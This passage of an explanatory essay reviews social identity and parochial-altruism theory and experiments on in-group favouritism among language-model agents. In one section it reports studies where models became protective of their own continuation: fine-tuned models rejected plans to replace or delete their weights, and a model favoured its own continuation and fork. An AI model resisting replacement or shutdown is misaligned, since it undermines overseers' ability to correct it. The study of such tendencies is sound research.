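The experimenters then added a peer who gave the correct answer. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a dissenter from that group made almost no difference (16.4 per cent), but a dissenter from the other group made the model more likely to follow the majority (21.4 per cent). Soffer and colleagues call this non-rational, but comparative fit could explain it. When every insider gives one answer and the only outsider gives another, the group labels match the disagreement exactly, so the boundary between the groups should become more salient.

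The labels may have affected which answers the models relied on without changing the models' self-conception. Most of the effect also disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, which looks more like a response to a shallow cue than a settled identity. The rates were then 8.1 per cent with a majority from their own group and 5.6 per cent with a majority from the other group, against 6.7 per cent without labels.

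The boundary also shifted with context in Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued credits for almost any other model as highly as its own. But it favoured its continuation and its fork over other models when the prompt described a repeated evaluation that scored each model on its average credits. They interpret this as a strategy suited to that setting, so a boundary can move because of calculation as well as identification.

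Training can move the boundary further than these prompts did. Hao and Ho trained separate versions of five open-weight models to define "I" in different ways, such as the model's weights, the running conversation, or the whole model family. They trained each version on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs. The answers explained what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no preferences or intentions.

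The models nevertheless became more protective of whatever they were trained to identify with. Those trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete those weights. Those trained to identify with their family became 27 points more likely to reject a plan to retire the model series, but 17 to 35 points less likely to reject other changes, such as replacing their own weights. This resembles functional antagonism, since concern for the family seems to have displaced concern for the individual model.

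The training also changed whether the models saw a duplicate as themselves. Hao and Ho described another running system with the same weights, memories and goals, and asked the models whether it was the same individual. The original models said yes less than 1 per cent of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights said yes 70 per cent of the time, and those trained to identify with the conversation never did.

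Hao and Ho then asked whether the model would accept being shut down and replaced. Models that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time if the replacement was the duplicate and 18 per cent if it was an unrelated model. For models that identified with the conversation, the figures were 11 and 5 per cent. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The choices were also hypothetical, so they don't show what the models would do with real control over a shutdown.

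### What an agent may lack

Self-categorization theory explains where people draw the line between "us" and "them", but Hornsey notes that it has no explicit account of why they favour their own side. Social identity theory attributes this favouritism to people's wish to think well of themselves. An agent without that wish might draw such a line and still treat both sides alike.

Even in people, the evidence for this motive is mixed. Hogg and Abrams derived two predictions from it in 1990: people with low self-esteem should show more bias, and showing bias should raise self-esteem. A later review found more support for the second than the first. Defenders of the theory reply that researchers usually measured how people felt about themselves as individuals, while the theory is about how they feel as members of a group.

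Hogg later proposed that people also turn to groups to reduce uncertainty about what to think and do. Language models may have a rough counterpart. According to Beckmann and Butlin, models work by adopting a persona that suits the context, and a group label narrows down which persona that is. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 different roles and identified the main ways their internal activity varied. In two of the models, the second-largest dimension of variation ran from roles such as "swarm" and "hive" to roles such as "teenager" and "amateur". A model that uses a group label in this way would act as it predicts group members would act, so it would favour the group if it predicted that members would, without self-esteem as a motive.

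The theory may also assume more continuity than an agent has. Accessibility depends partly on a person's past, and many agents begin each conversation with no memory of the last. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts even through a single conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and similar weights connect one processing step to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each earlier word and uses them later. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it planned to use "rabbit" before it began the line, and that plan shaped the words leading up to it. If the company switched to another model mid-line, the new model would have to reread the text and might end with "habit" instead.

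In self-categorization theory, people form their self-image anew in each situation, so the theory does not require a self that stays the same. But an agent's attachment to a group can only outlast a conversation if something carries it forward, such as the weights, a stored memory or a prompt that the company uses in every conversation.

### Criticisms of the theory

Critics consider functional antagonism too rigid, because people can hold several identities at once, and Hornsey reports that researchers have been quietly retreating from it. If an agent identifies with both its clinic and the other copies of its model, the original theory suggests that the more salient membership will push the other aside, while critics would expect both to influence the agent. Critics also say that the theory's emphasis on depersonalization obscures how much disagreement real groups tolerate.

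A more basic objection is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. Researchers can attribute a boundary that moves to a change in fit, and one that stays put to a highly accessible category. The theory's claims about identification and favouritism are similarly hard to disprove. Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found only a weak and inconsistent correlation between them, and Turner replied that the theory had never predicted a simple one, because a group's norms and circumstances also matter. Experiments on AI agents could test the theory more strictly, because a researcher can write every word of the prompt, calculate the meta-contrast ratio in advance, and run the same model thousands of times to see whether the boundary moves as predicted.

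Critics have also repeatedly argued that both theories explain favouritism better than hostility. Identifying with clinic A may explain why its agent puts A's patients first, but it gives the agent little reason to leave a slot empty just to keep a B patient out.

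## Does helping one's own group require harming others?

If identifying with clinic A gives an agent little reason to hurt clinic B's patients, hostility needs another explanation. One influential theory holds that generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders evolved together in humans because groups with both traits won wars. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace the idea to Darwin and summarise it as a joint evolution of "in-group love" and "out-group hate". On this theory, each trait needed the other to spread, but that does not mean a person who has one must also have the other.

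### A model of altruism and war

The economists Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated this idea with 20 groups of 26 adults each. They chose the numbers to approximate how hunter-gatherers lived more than about 7,000 years ago. Each person inherits two traits. One determines whether they are altruistic, meaning that they help their group at a loss to themselves, and the other whether they are parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

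| Type | Pays to help own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

In peacetime, the people who do best are tolerant non-altruists. An altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The group gains twice what the altruist paid, but the altruist's own share is less than 0.001. A tolerant person also earns 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026 in total, through trade and the sharing of risks. Parochial people earn nothing from outsiders. Each person's payoff is therefore:

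payoff = 0.02 × (altruists' share of own group) − 0.01 if altruistic + 0.026 × (tolerant people's share of the other group) if tolerant and at peace

People with higher payoffs have more children, so within any group both altruism and parochialism tend to die out.

War can reverse this. In each generation every group meets another, and two rules determine whether they fight:

chance of hostility = 1 − (tolerant share of one group × tolerant share of the other)

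chance that hostility becomes war = difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists

The second rule reflects the tendency of humans and other primates to avoid evenly matched fights.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 60 per cent of group X and 30 per cent of group Y, while tolerant people make up 20 per cent of X and 50 per cent of Y. The chance of hostility is 90 per cent, and hostility becomes war 30 per cent of the time, so the groups go to war 27 per cent of the time. Under the rules in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), X wins 65 per cent of these wars and the rest end in a draw. Either way, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If X wins, 75 per cent of Y's survivors die too, because the death rate among the losers is 2.5 times the gap in parochial altruists. In total, Y then loses about 76 per cent of its people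 and X about 8 per cent, and children of X's members fill the empty places. If the gap were 40 points instead of 30, defeat would wipe Y out.

In Choi and Bowles's model, neither altruism nor parochialism can spread without the other. Altruists who aren't parochial don't start wars, and because the model keeps group size fixed in peacetime, a generous group leaves no more descendants than a selfish one. People who are parochial but not altruistic lose the gains from peaceful contact and aren't willing to fight. A group in which many people have both traits can conquer its neighbours.

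Fighters still do worse than the other members of their own group. Each of them makes victory a little more likely, but the added risk of death far outweighs that benefit. The trait survives because evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars are between a group with many parochial altruists and a group with few. The gains from victory therefore go mainly to other parochial altruists, and the losses fall mainly on the other three types.

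The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War in this state killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars were most frequent between the two states, when 40 to 70 per cent of people were parochial altruists, because groups were more often unevenly matched.

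Increasing group size or migration made groups more alike, which reduced the share of parochial altruists. Heavier losses among the defeated increased that share.

Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence that genes for parochialism or altruism exist. They show only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together. The two traits are also inherited independently in their model. A parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have children with all four combinations of the traits with equal probability, so nothing in the model makes a generous individual hostile.

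Part of the link between helping one's own group and harming others also comes from how the model defines its types. Tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks. The model therefore leaves out people who would die to defend their group but wish outsiders no harm, so it can't show whether a group of such people would have done just as well.

Later work suggests that competition between groups is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated a game in which two players take turns giving each other money, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Competition between groups produced cooperation only when relatively few people migrated, they migrated before playing rather than after, and the outcome of a contest depended very heavily on which group had more resources. Otherwise groups quickly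 became so similar that it hardly mattered which of them won.

Repeated dealings between the same two people also failed to sustain cooperation. When Efferson and colleagues combined them with competition between groups, players evolved to give generously to insiders and return their generosity, but to give outsiders little and return less than they received. Players in this game can't destroy anything, so the worst they can do to an outsider is give nothing. Competition between groups can therefore favour people who neglect outsiders without wanting to harm them.

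### Favouritism without war

Favouritism can also spread when groups never fight. In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a grid, each with a visible tag such as a colour. An agent could slightly lower its own chance of reproducing to raise a neighbour's chance by more. It inherited one rule for neighbours with its own tag and another for all other neighbours, so it might help everyone, no one, only those with its tag or only those with a different one. Offspring appeared next to their parent and usually inherited its tag and rules.

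Helping only agents with the same tag became the most common strategy, and the agents that used it were indifferent to outsiders rather than hostile. A neighbour with the same tag is often a relative with the same rules, so helping it tends to benefit another helper, whereas a neighbour with a different tag is less likely to be related and may take help without giving any.

Critics doubt that the tags explain much of the agents' cooperation. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) reports that removing groups from the simulation increases cooperation, and that the original results are sensitive to assumptions about geography. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model adds little to our understanding of ethnocentrism. Children live beside their parents on the grid, so helping neighbours already means helping relatives. The tags may better explain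 why agents refuse to help outsiders than why they help anyone.

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, replaced the grid with reputations and inheritance with copying. Their 100 agents belong to five fixed populations. In each of 5,000 games per generation, one agent decides whether to give up 0.7 units so that another gains 1. Agents usually evolve to help those whose reputation is at least as good as their own. They also have a level of prejudice from 0 to 1, by which they mark down an outsider's reputation:

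reputation the agent sees = outsider's reputation × (1 − prejudice)

An agent with a reputation of 2 would normally help an outsider with a reputation of 3. At a prejudice level of 0.5, it treats the outsider's reputation as 1.5 and refuses to help. Its own group considers the refusal justified, so its reputation there does not fall.

After each generation, some agents copy another agent's strategy, and they are more likely to copy agents that have earned more. Occasional random changes introduce prejudice into a population that starts with none. Prejudiced agents keep what they would have spent helping outsiders and still receive help from their own group, so they earn more and others copy them. When agents could also evolve whom to play with and whom to copy, prejudice took hold within 10,000 generations.

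Whitaker and colleagues describe prejudice as hostility to outsiders, but their agents can only withhold help. Reputations range from −5 to 5, and prejudice moves an outsider's reputation toward zero, so it also makes outsiders with bad reputations look better. A fully prejudiced agent treats every outsider's reputation as zero, which is closer to ignoring outsiders than to hating them.

Their results also show that a population can cooperate without much prejudice. The overall level of cooperation was the same in two settings. In one, agents played almost entirely with outsiders and copied from the whole population half the time, and average prejudice was at most 0.1. In the other, agents mostly played with and copied insiders, and average prejudice was 0.6 to 0.7.

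### What people do when harm is optional

Choi and Bowles offer their model as an explanation for the results of an experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published in 2006. Each game had three players, drawn from two indigenous groups, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The first player received 10 kina, the local currency, and chose how much to give to the second. The third had 5 kina and could spend 1 or 2 to punish the first, who lost 3 kina for each kina spent.

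Observers punished stinginess much more when the victim came from their own group, regardless of the offender's group. People also expected observers from their own group to be lenient, and they gave less when the observer shared their group.

The observers' punishments seem more like selective protection than a wish to hurt outsiders. When both the offender and the victim were outsiders, observers punished less than when the victim was one of their own, even though a hostile observer could have used the offence as an excuse to take an outsider's money. Choi and Bowles instead emphasise that observers punished outsiders who had treated an insider badly more harshly than insiders who had done the same. That difference might reflect hostility towards outsiders or leniency towards one's own group.

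The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that people can be attached to their own group without disliking others, and that a good deal of discrimination comes from reserving help for insiders. To test this, researchers need to let people help their group without hurting anyone. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game in 2008 that allows this. Each player belongs to one of two groups and decides what to do with some tokens. The table shows what one token does in a common version with three players per group.

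| Use of one token | Player | Each of two insiders | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the group | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Help the group and harm the other | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the experiment, players could help their group in a way that harmed outsiders or in a way that did not. Both options cost the player the same and benefited the group equally, so only a player who placed negative weight on outsiders' welfare had a reason to choose the harmful one. Players put almost everything they contributed into the harmless option. When group members could talk beforehand, they helped their group more but did not harm the other group more.

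In an older version of the game, players can't help their group without harming the other group. Suppose a player gives each insider's welfare a weight of 1 and each outsider's a weight of 0.3. Keeping a token is worth 2. Using it gives 1 each to the player and two other insiders but takes 1 from each of three outsiders, which the player values at 1 + 2 − 0.9, or 2.1. The player therefore uses the token, harming three people whose welfare they value. In this version, people who care a lot about their group may do as much damage as people who hate outsiders. Wars often resemble this version, so willingness to fight in one is poor evidence of hatred.

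Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) used both versions in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*. They first measured each person's altruism, by having them divide money between themselves and an insider, and then their parochialism, by having them divide money between an insider and an outsider. Among 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 in the version without a harmless option, altruism and parochialism each separately predicted doing more damage.

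Among 425 American Democrats and Republicans who could give to a harmless option or a harmful one, those with less parochial attitudes to outsiders gave more to the harmless option and less to the harmful one. More altruistic people gave more to both, although the relationship with harmful giving was weak. Offering a harmless option therefore did not completely separate altruism from harm.

*Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (Böhm, 2016) calls parochial altruism weak if people help their own group but not outsiders, and strong if they also harm outsiders. Strong parochialism was rare in the five studies by Böhm and colleagues. Of the 2,156 measurements, about half showed roughly equal treatment of insiders and outsiders and another 43 per cent showed weak parochialism, which leaves at most about 6 per cent for the strong kind.

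Generous people were usually less parochial. In the German and American samples, altruism towards an insider correlated with fairer treatment of outsiders at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, also found that among 4,846 people in randomly assigned teams, those who gave more to a stranger showed less preference for identifying with their own team. If in-group love normally brought out-group hate with it, we would expect the opposite pattern.

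A minority of participants in the minimal group studies did show hostility towards outsiders, as did Chen and Li's players when they were behind. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues propose in *Parochial reciprocity* that people harm outsiders mainly in response to harm that their group has suffered or expects to suffer. They argue there is little evidence that people harm outsiders unconditionally. On this account, a peaceful group can turn aggressive if its members wrongly believe an attack is coming.

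### Does the theory describe people today?

Even among people who live with deadly conflict, the evidence only partly supports the theory. Böhm and colleagues studied 111 Nyangatom, members of a small society in Ethiopia whose clashes with neighbouring peoples are often deadly. Among those who lived near the border, 54 per cent had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16 per cent further inland. The border residents were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom than those inland, as Choi and Bowles would predict, but no more parochial. In both places nearly everyone was weakly parochial towards a hostile neighbouring group, meaning that they put their own people first but did not sacrifice their own people's gains to hurt that group.

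People can also feel differently about different out-groups. In another of the five studies, 236 Americans each divided money in two settings, one with the pair of groups they thought were most in conflict and one with the pair they thought were least. They were slightly more parochial in the first setting and equally altruistic in both. Choi and Bowles give each person a single attitude to all outsiders, so their model can't reproduce this difference. But neither study could assign people to live with conflict, so other differences may explain some of the results.

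*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015) reports field experiments conducted in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. Donations to both the in-group and the out-group fell. This is harder still to reconcile with the theory that conflict makes people both kinder to insiders and harsher to outsiders, which predicts that donations to the in-group would rise.

Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune doubt that parochial altruism explains how people in modern groups behave. They think people help insiders mainly because they expect help in return and care about their reputation within the group. Yamagishi explained minimal group results the same way. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, consider a version of this idea in which reputation matters more inside the group than outside it. They hypothesised that people judging a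 refusal to help would pay more attention to whether the person refused had a bad reputation when everyone involved was an insider. People who reason this way may neglect outsiders because their own group does not keep track of how its members treat them.

Hannes Rusch objected in a 2014 review that the theory oversimplifies the link between war and altruism and fails to account for defence and for peaceful relations between groups. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version implausible because of the extra assumptions it needs. They think a cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, is still worth testing. Choi and Bowles themselves noted that applying the model to people today requires adding cultural learning, since teaching can redirect or even override parochialism.

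### The conditions behind the models

In all three models, selection can favour helping insiders over outsiders, but under different conditions. The table compares Choi and Bowles's war model, Hammond and Axelrod's grid model, and Whitaker and colleagues' reputation model.

| Condition | War model | Grid model | Reputation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compete as groups | Yes, winners replace losers | No | No |
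| Agents can tell who is an outsider | Yes | Yes, by an inherited tag | Yes, by a fixed trait and a level of prejudice |
| Successful strategies spread | Through children | Through offspring | Through copying |
| Agents interact locally | Mostly, within groups of 26 | Yes, with neighbours | Varies between experiments |

The war model is the only one of the three that depends on competition between groups, and the only one in which individuals sacrifice something to harm outsiders. Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh published another model in 2011 in which altruism and hostility evolve together. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* classes it with the war model, as one in which traits that benefit a group spread because groups compete over food, mates or territory.

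The other conditions matter even without war. An agent can reserve its help for insiders only if something marks them out, though the mark can be arbitrary. Agents copy whatever earned the most, so favouritism can spread without anyone intending it. In a version of the reputation model with one large and one small population, prejudice spread more easily than when the two were equal in size. Prejudice that benefited agents spread quickly through the small population, and agents in the large one then copied it.

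Local interaction protects agents from the consequences of neglecting outsiders. In the reputation model, prejudice could take hold once agents played at least a fifth of their games with insiders. Below that, they depended so heavily on outsiders' help that a bad reputation among them was too damaging. Prejudice was also much harder to reverse than to start. When Whitaker and colleagues began with a fully prejudiced population, prejudice fell only if agents played about nine in ten games with outsiders, and it fell further when the population contained more distinct groups.

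## Do language-model agents favour a group they were arbitrarily put in?

The simulated agents in evolutionary models favour insiders because strategies that do so earn more and spread. Language models did not evolve this way, so any favouritism they show must come from human writing, later training or what they encounter while they work. Researchers have started to test for it by giving agents meaningless group labels, as Tajfel did with schoolboys. Most of the agents favour their own group, though perhaps not out of anything like loyalty.

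### Kappas and Tilons

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) divided a community of 20 agents into two groups of ten, called Kappa and Tilon. The names meant nothing, and the standing instructions did not mention groups. On each turn, the program chose an agent and paired it at random with another. The chosen agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise, or gossip about someone else.

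Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5, and saw these scores before it acted. Fixed rules changed them. A compliment, for example, raised each partner's trust in the other by 0.15, and a criticism lowered it by the same amount. Lee then compared the scores:

bias = average trust in own group − average trust in the other group

Six open-weight models, all small by current standards, ran 20 times in each of three conditions, which makes 360 simulations of 500 turns.

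| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models came to trust their own group more when agents could see which group their partner belonged to, but bias stayed close to zero when they could not. Self-categorization theory predicts this pattern, since a category should guide behaviour only while it is salient. The labels needed little emphasis to become salient, as the models still showed between a third and four fifths of the bias in a further test where the prompt mentioned only the agent's own label and its partner's.

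The size of the bias depends on the simulation's rules as well as on the models. In 500 turns each agent acts only about 25 times, but every friendly act raises trust on both sides. Lee estimates from a simplified version of the simulation that each percentage point of extra friendliness towards insiders adds about 0.012 to the final bias. The bias was still growing when the simulations stopped.

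In the third condition, each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. According to the theory that Tajfel questioned, competition for scarce resources drives hostility between groups, so this limit should have increased the bias. But the average bias was lower in every model, although Lee tested only for an increase.

Part of the reason may be that Qwen3 had favoured insiders partly by cooperating with them, and could now do so less often. But Llama 3.1 rarely cooperated anyway, and its bias still fell by about 70 per cent. It complimented almost everyone, so its compliments could favour insiders only slightly. The limit also applied to each agent separately, so neither group could gain at the other's expense. The experiment is therefore a weak test of competition between groups for the same resource.

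### Warmth withheld

When the labels were shown, Llama 3.1 complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, and more often gave outsiders a neutral greeting. An auditor who only counted the agents' actions would probably have missed this bias, because showing the labels changed the share of each kind of action in Llama 3.1 by at most 0.6 percentage points, and no model criticised or gossiped more than before.

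Two consecutive turns by one Qwen3 agent illustrate this, though neither message would worry anyone who read it alone. The agent, which had a trust score of 0.5 for both partners, told the outsider its name and said it was nice to meet them. It then praised the insider's "willingness to engage in constructive dialogue".

Agents were mostly just less kind to outsiders. In the Falcon simulations, making the group labels visible lowered average trust in outsiders to 0.62 but left trust in insiders at 0.67. This resembles the neglect of outsiders in evolutionary models without war and is far from out-group hate.

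Some hostility appeared when Lee told agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could give them an advantage. Qwen3, which had almost never gossiped before, now aimed gossip disproportionately at outsiders. But in four of the six models, the overall bias was smaller than under the original instructions. Three of those four now complimented nearly everyone, perhaps because the new instructions made cooperation seem more important.

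Lee also asked the agents for a one-sentence reason for each action. When labels were visible, the agents named a group in 7 to 31 per cent of their reasons, depending on the model. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral greeting by saying that it and its partner were "from rival groups", though nothing in the prompt had called them rivals. It may have filled in what groups are usually like in human stories, which would fit the idea that a model given a group label acts as it predicts group members would.

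### Whom to believe

Chen's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026) removed the long history of interaction. Chen reports that agents who had just joined an arbitrary group still favoured it when they made a single allocation, at no loss to themselves. The effect was stronger among members of a minority.

Arbitrary labels also affect whose answers agents accept. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models placed in Group Blue adopted a wrong answer 16.4 per cent of the time when seven Blue peers gave it, but only 4.2 per cent of the time when seven Green peers did. Models discounted outsiders more when the groups were labelled by colour than when they were labelled with the names of real model families.

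Ignoring outsiders helped in this experiment because they were always wrong. *Truth or Tribe* examines what happens when outsiders are right. Each agent had a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. It answered a multiple-choice question alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona.

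When both peers were wrong, agents that had first been right were more likely to switch to the more similar peer's answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 4 percentage points when one peer was only slightly more similar to the agent than the other. It was 21 points when one peer was almost identical to the agent and the other had nothing in common with it.

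With peers that far apart, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on which of them knew the answer:

| Who was right | GPT-4o's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither peer | 53% |
| Only the dissimilar peer | 58% |
| Only the similar peer | 87% |

A correct answer from the similar peer was worth about 34 points, compared with about 5 from the dissimilar peer. The preference was strongest in subjects where the model did badly on its own, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt hid the peers' personas.

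These groups are not arbitrary, however, because a persona can suggest who is likely to be right. In the sample prompt, the software engineer's similar peer is a data scientist who thinks analytically, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition. The personas covered many occupations, so the similar peer can't always have been better qualified, but the experiment does not separate trust in similar peers from trust in apparent expertise. The agents were also playing characters, and may have predicted that their character would listen to someone similar.

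### When generosity has a price

None of these agents had to give up anything for their group. Chen thinks this explains much of the apparent favouritism, and tested the idea in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received.

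Each agent then made several further allocations in separate calls, with no memory of one when it made the next. Chen changed one feature at a time. In the free version, the agent could only split ten points between an insider and an outsider. In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6. Two comparisons separate the label from the history:

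label effect = favouritism with labels shown − favouritism with labels hidden (no log in either case)

history effect = favouritism with the log − favouritism without it (labels shown in both cases)

Earlier experiments had not separated these two effects. In Lee's simulation, for example, an agent saw its partner's label next to trust scores that already reflected hundreds of turns of biased behaviour. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), which follows agents' choices on Tajfel's payoff matrices over time, does not separate them either.

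Chen ran fifteen OpenAI models through all the tests and three Claude models through the most important ones. These are some of the results, in points out of 10:

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
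| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

When agents could keep nothing for themselves, the label alone had an effect of more than 3 points on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, and more than 6 points on seven of them. When agents could keep some, the typical label effect on the 12 models fell from about 6 points to about 2, and the history effect was larger than the label effect on 13 of the 15 models. The history effect was usually small when agents could keep nothing, partly because the label had already pushed many of them close to the maximum.

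When the split doesn't affect the agent's own payoff, the prompt's wording explains some of the group label's effect. The original prompt told the agent "you receive nothing either way". Deleting that sentence left the payoffs unchanged, but it cut the share of agents that gave one side everything from more than half to a quarter. Having nothing at stake seems to lead the model to act out its group membership.

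The drop from 6 points to 2 exaggerates the change, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. In one test where agents could keep points, they kept about four and gave roughly 4.3 to the insider and 1.7 to the outsider. The gap was only about 2.6 points, but the insider still received 72 per cent of what the agents gave. When agents kept none, a gap of 6.2 points meant the insider received 81 per cent, which is not much higher.

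Some of the history effect is greater generosity. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a log, agents on all but two of the models kept fewer than 3, so they had more to give to insiders. The label therefore probably matters more than it appears to from the raw points.

Chen also found that phrasing the costly task in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini. In the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points in all four phrasings tested. The effect also grew with experience. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Luna, but was still growing after ten in GPT-4.1.

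### Rewriting the history

A history of favouritism might build an agent's loyalty to its group, or it might show the agent how members behave. To test these explanations, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In a partisan log, each group favoured itself. In an even-handed log, everyone split the points equally. In a reversed log, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

In a fourth log, each group again favoured its own members, but the particular insider the agent had to judge had always been stingy towards the agent, while the outsider had always been generous.

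| Model | Partisan log | Even-handed log | Reversed log | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6.0 | +1.2 | −5.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | +1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.8 | +0.3 | −8.7 | −8.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | +0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

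An even-handed log brought favouritism down to between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. A reversed log made every model favour the other group, in some cases by almost as much as a partisan log made it favour its own. This also answers part of the worry that models are repeating what they have read about Tajfel. A model that was reciting the textbook result would not favour outsiders because it had seen its own group do so. (The large label effect in the free version might still come from such reading.)

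When the individual and the group conflicted, eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider. The four that sided with the stingy insider were all small. Larger models seem better at tracking how each individual has behaved, and they use the group's behaviour mainly to judge strangers.

In these tests, the final choice identified the two candidates by name without showing their labels, so they don't show whether a visible label would have preserved some favouritism after an even-handed history. A visible label probably has some effect of its own, because when the labels were shown, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched from narrowly favouring the generous outsider to narrowly favouring the stingy insider.

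### Recognising the members

Agents often kept favouring their group after Chen hid the labels. Memory is a simpler explanation for this than an attachment that no longer needs a cue. If the log records A3 as a Circle, an agent can favour A3 as a Circle even when the current prompt leaves out the label.

Chen checked this by giving the same two candidates new names while leaving the old names in the log, so the agent could no longer connect either candidate with anything it had seen. Favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the labels were hidden. When they were shown, the new names made almost no difference on 11 models and changed favouritism by at most 1.4 points on the others.

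This alias control shows that the agents need some way to recognise an insider, either a label or a familiar name. It is weaker evidence against loyalty than it may seem, because even a loyal member can't favour other members without knowing who they are. The reversed log is stronger evidence, because there the agents knew who the insiders were and gave them less.

### The models that begin by sharing evenly

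GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in societies where it built up its own history, but it favoured insiders by 5.6 points after reading a partisan log. Chen argues that its apparent fairness had sustained itself, because every agent opened with an even split and so none of them ever saw another favour one group.

Results from two further logs support this. One log contained only the agent's own past choices from the partisan log, and the other contained only everyone else's. Astra's favouritism was 0.2 points after seeing its own choices and 5.0 after seeing the others'. Most other models followed the pattern in either log. Like Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 started by sharing evenly and became partisan when others had been.

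Claude Opus 5.5 copied selectively. It favoured outsiders by 3.2 points after a reversed log, but insiders by only 0.8 points after a partisan one. An agent that reproduced what it had seen would have followed both logs. Chen concludes that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. This reluctance presumably comes from training, though the experiment doesn't show which part. The Claude results come from eight societies per test, and Chen did not run the most capable Claude model.

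### Loyalty or copying?

According to Chen, most of these agents do what they have seen members of their group do, apply the same pattern to strangers with the same label, and make exceptions for individuals they know. Chen does not see this as loyalty to the group. If loyalty means giving insiders' welfare extra weight, the reversed logs are strong evidence against it. An agent that cared more about the Circles would have little reason to give most of its points to the Squares just because other Circles had done so.

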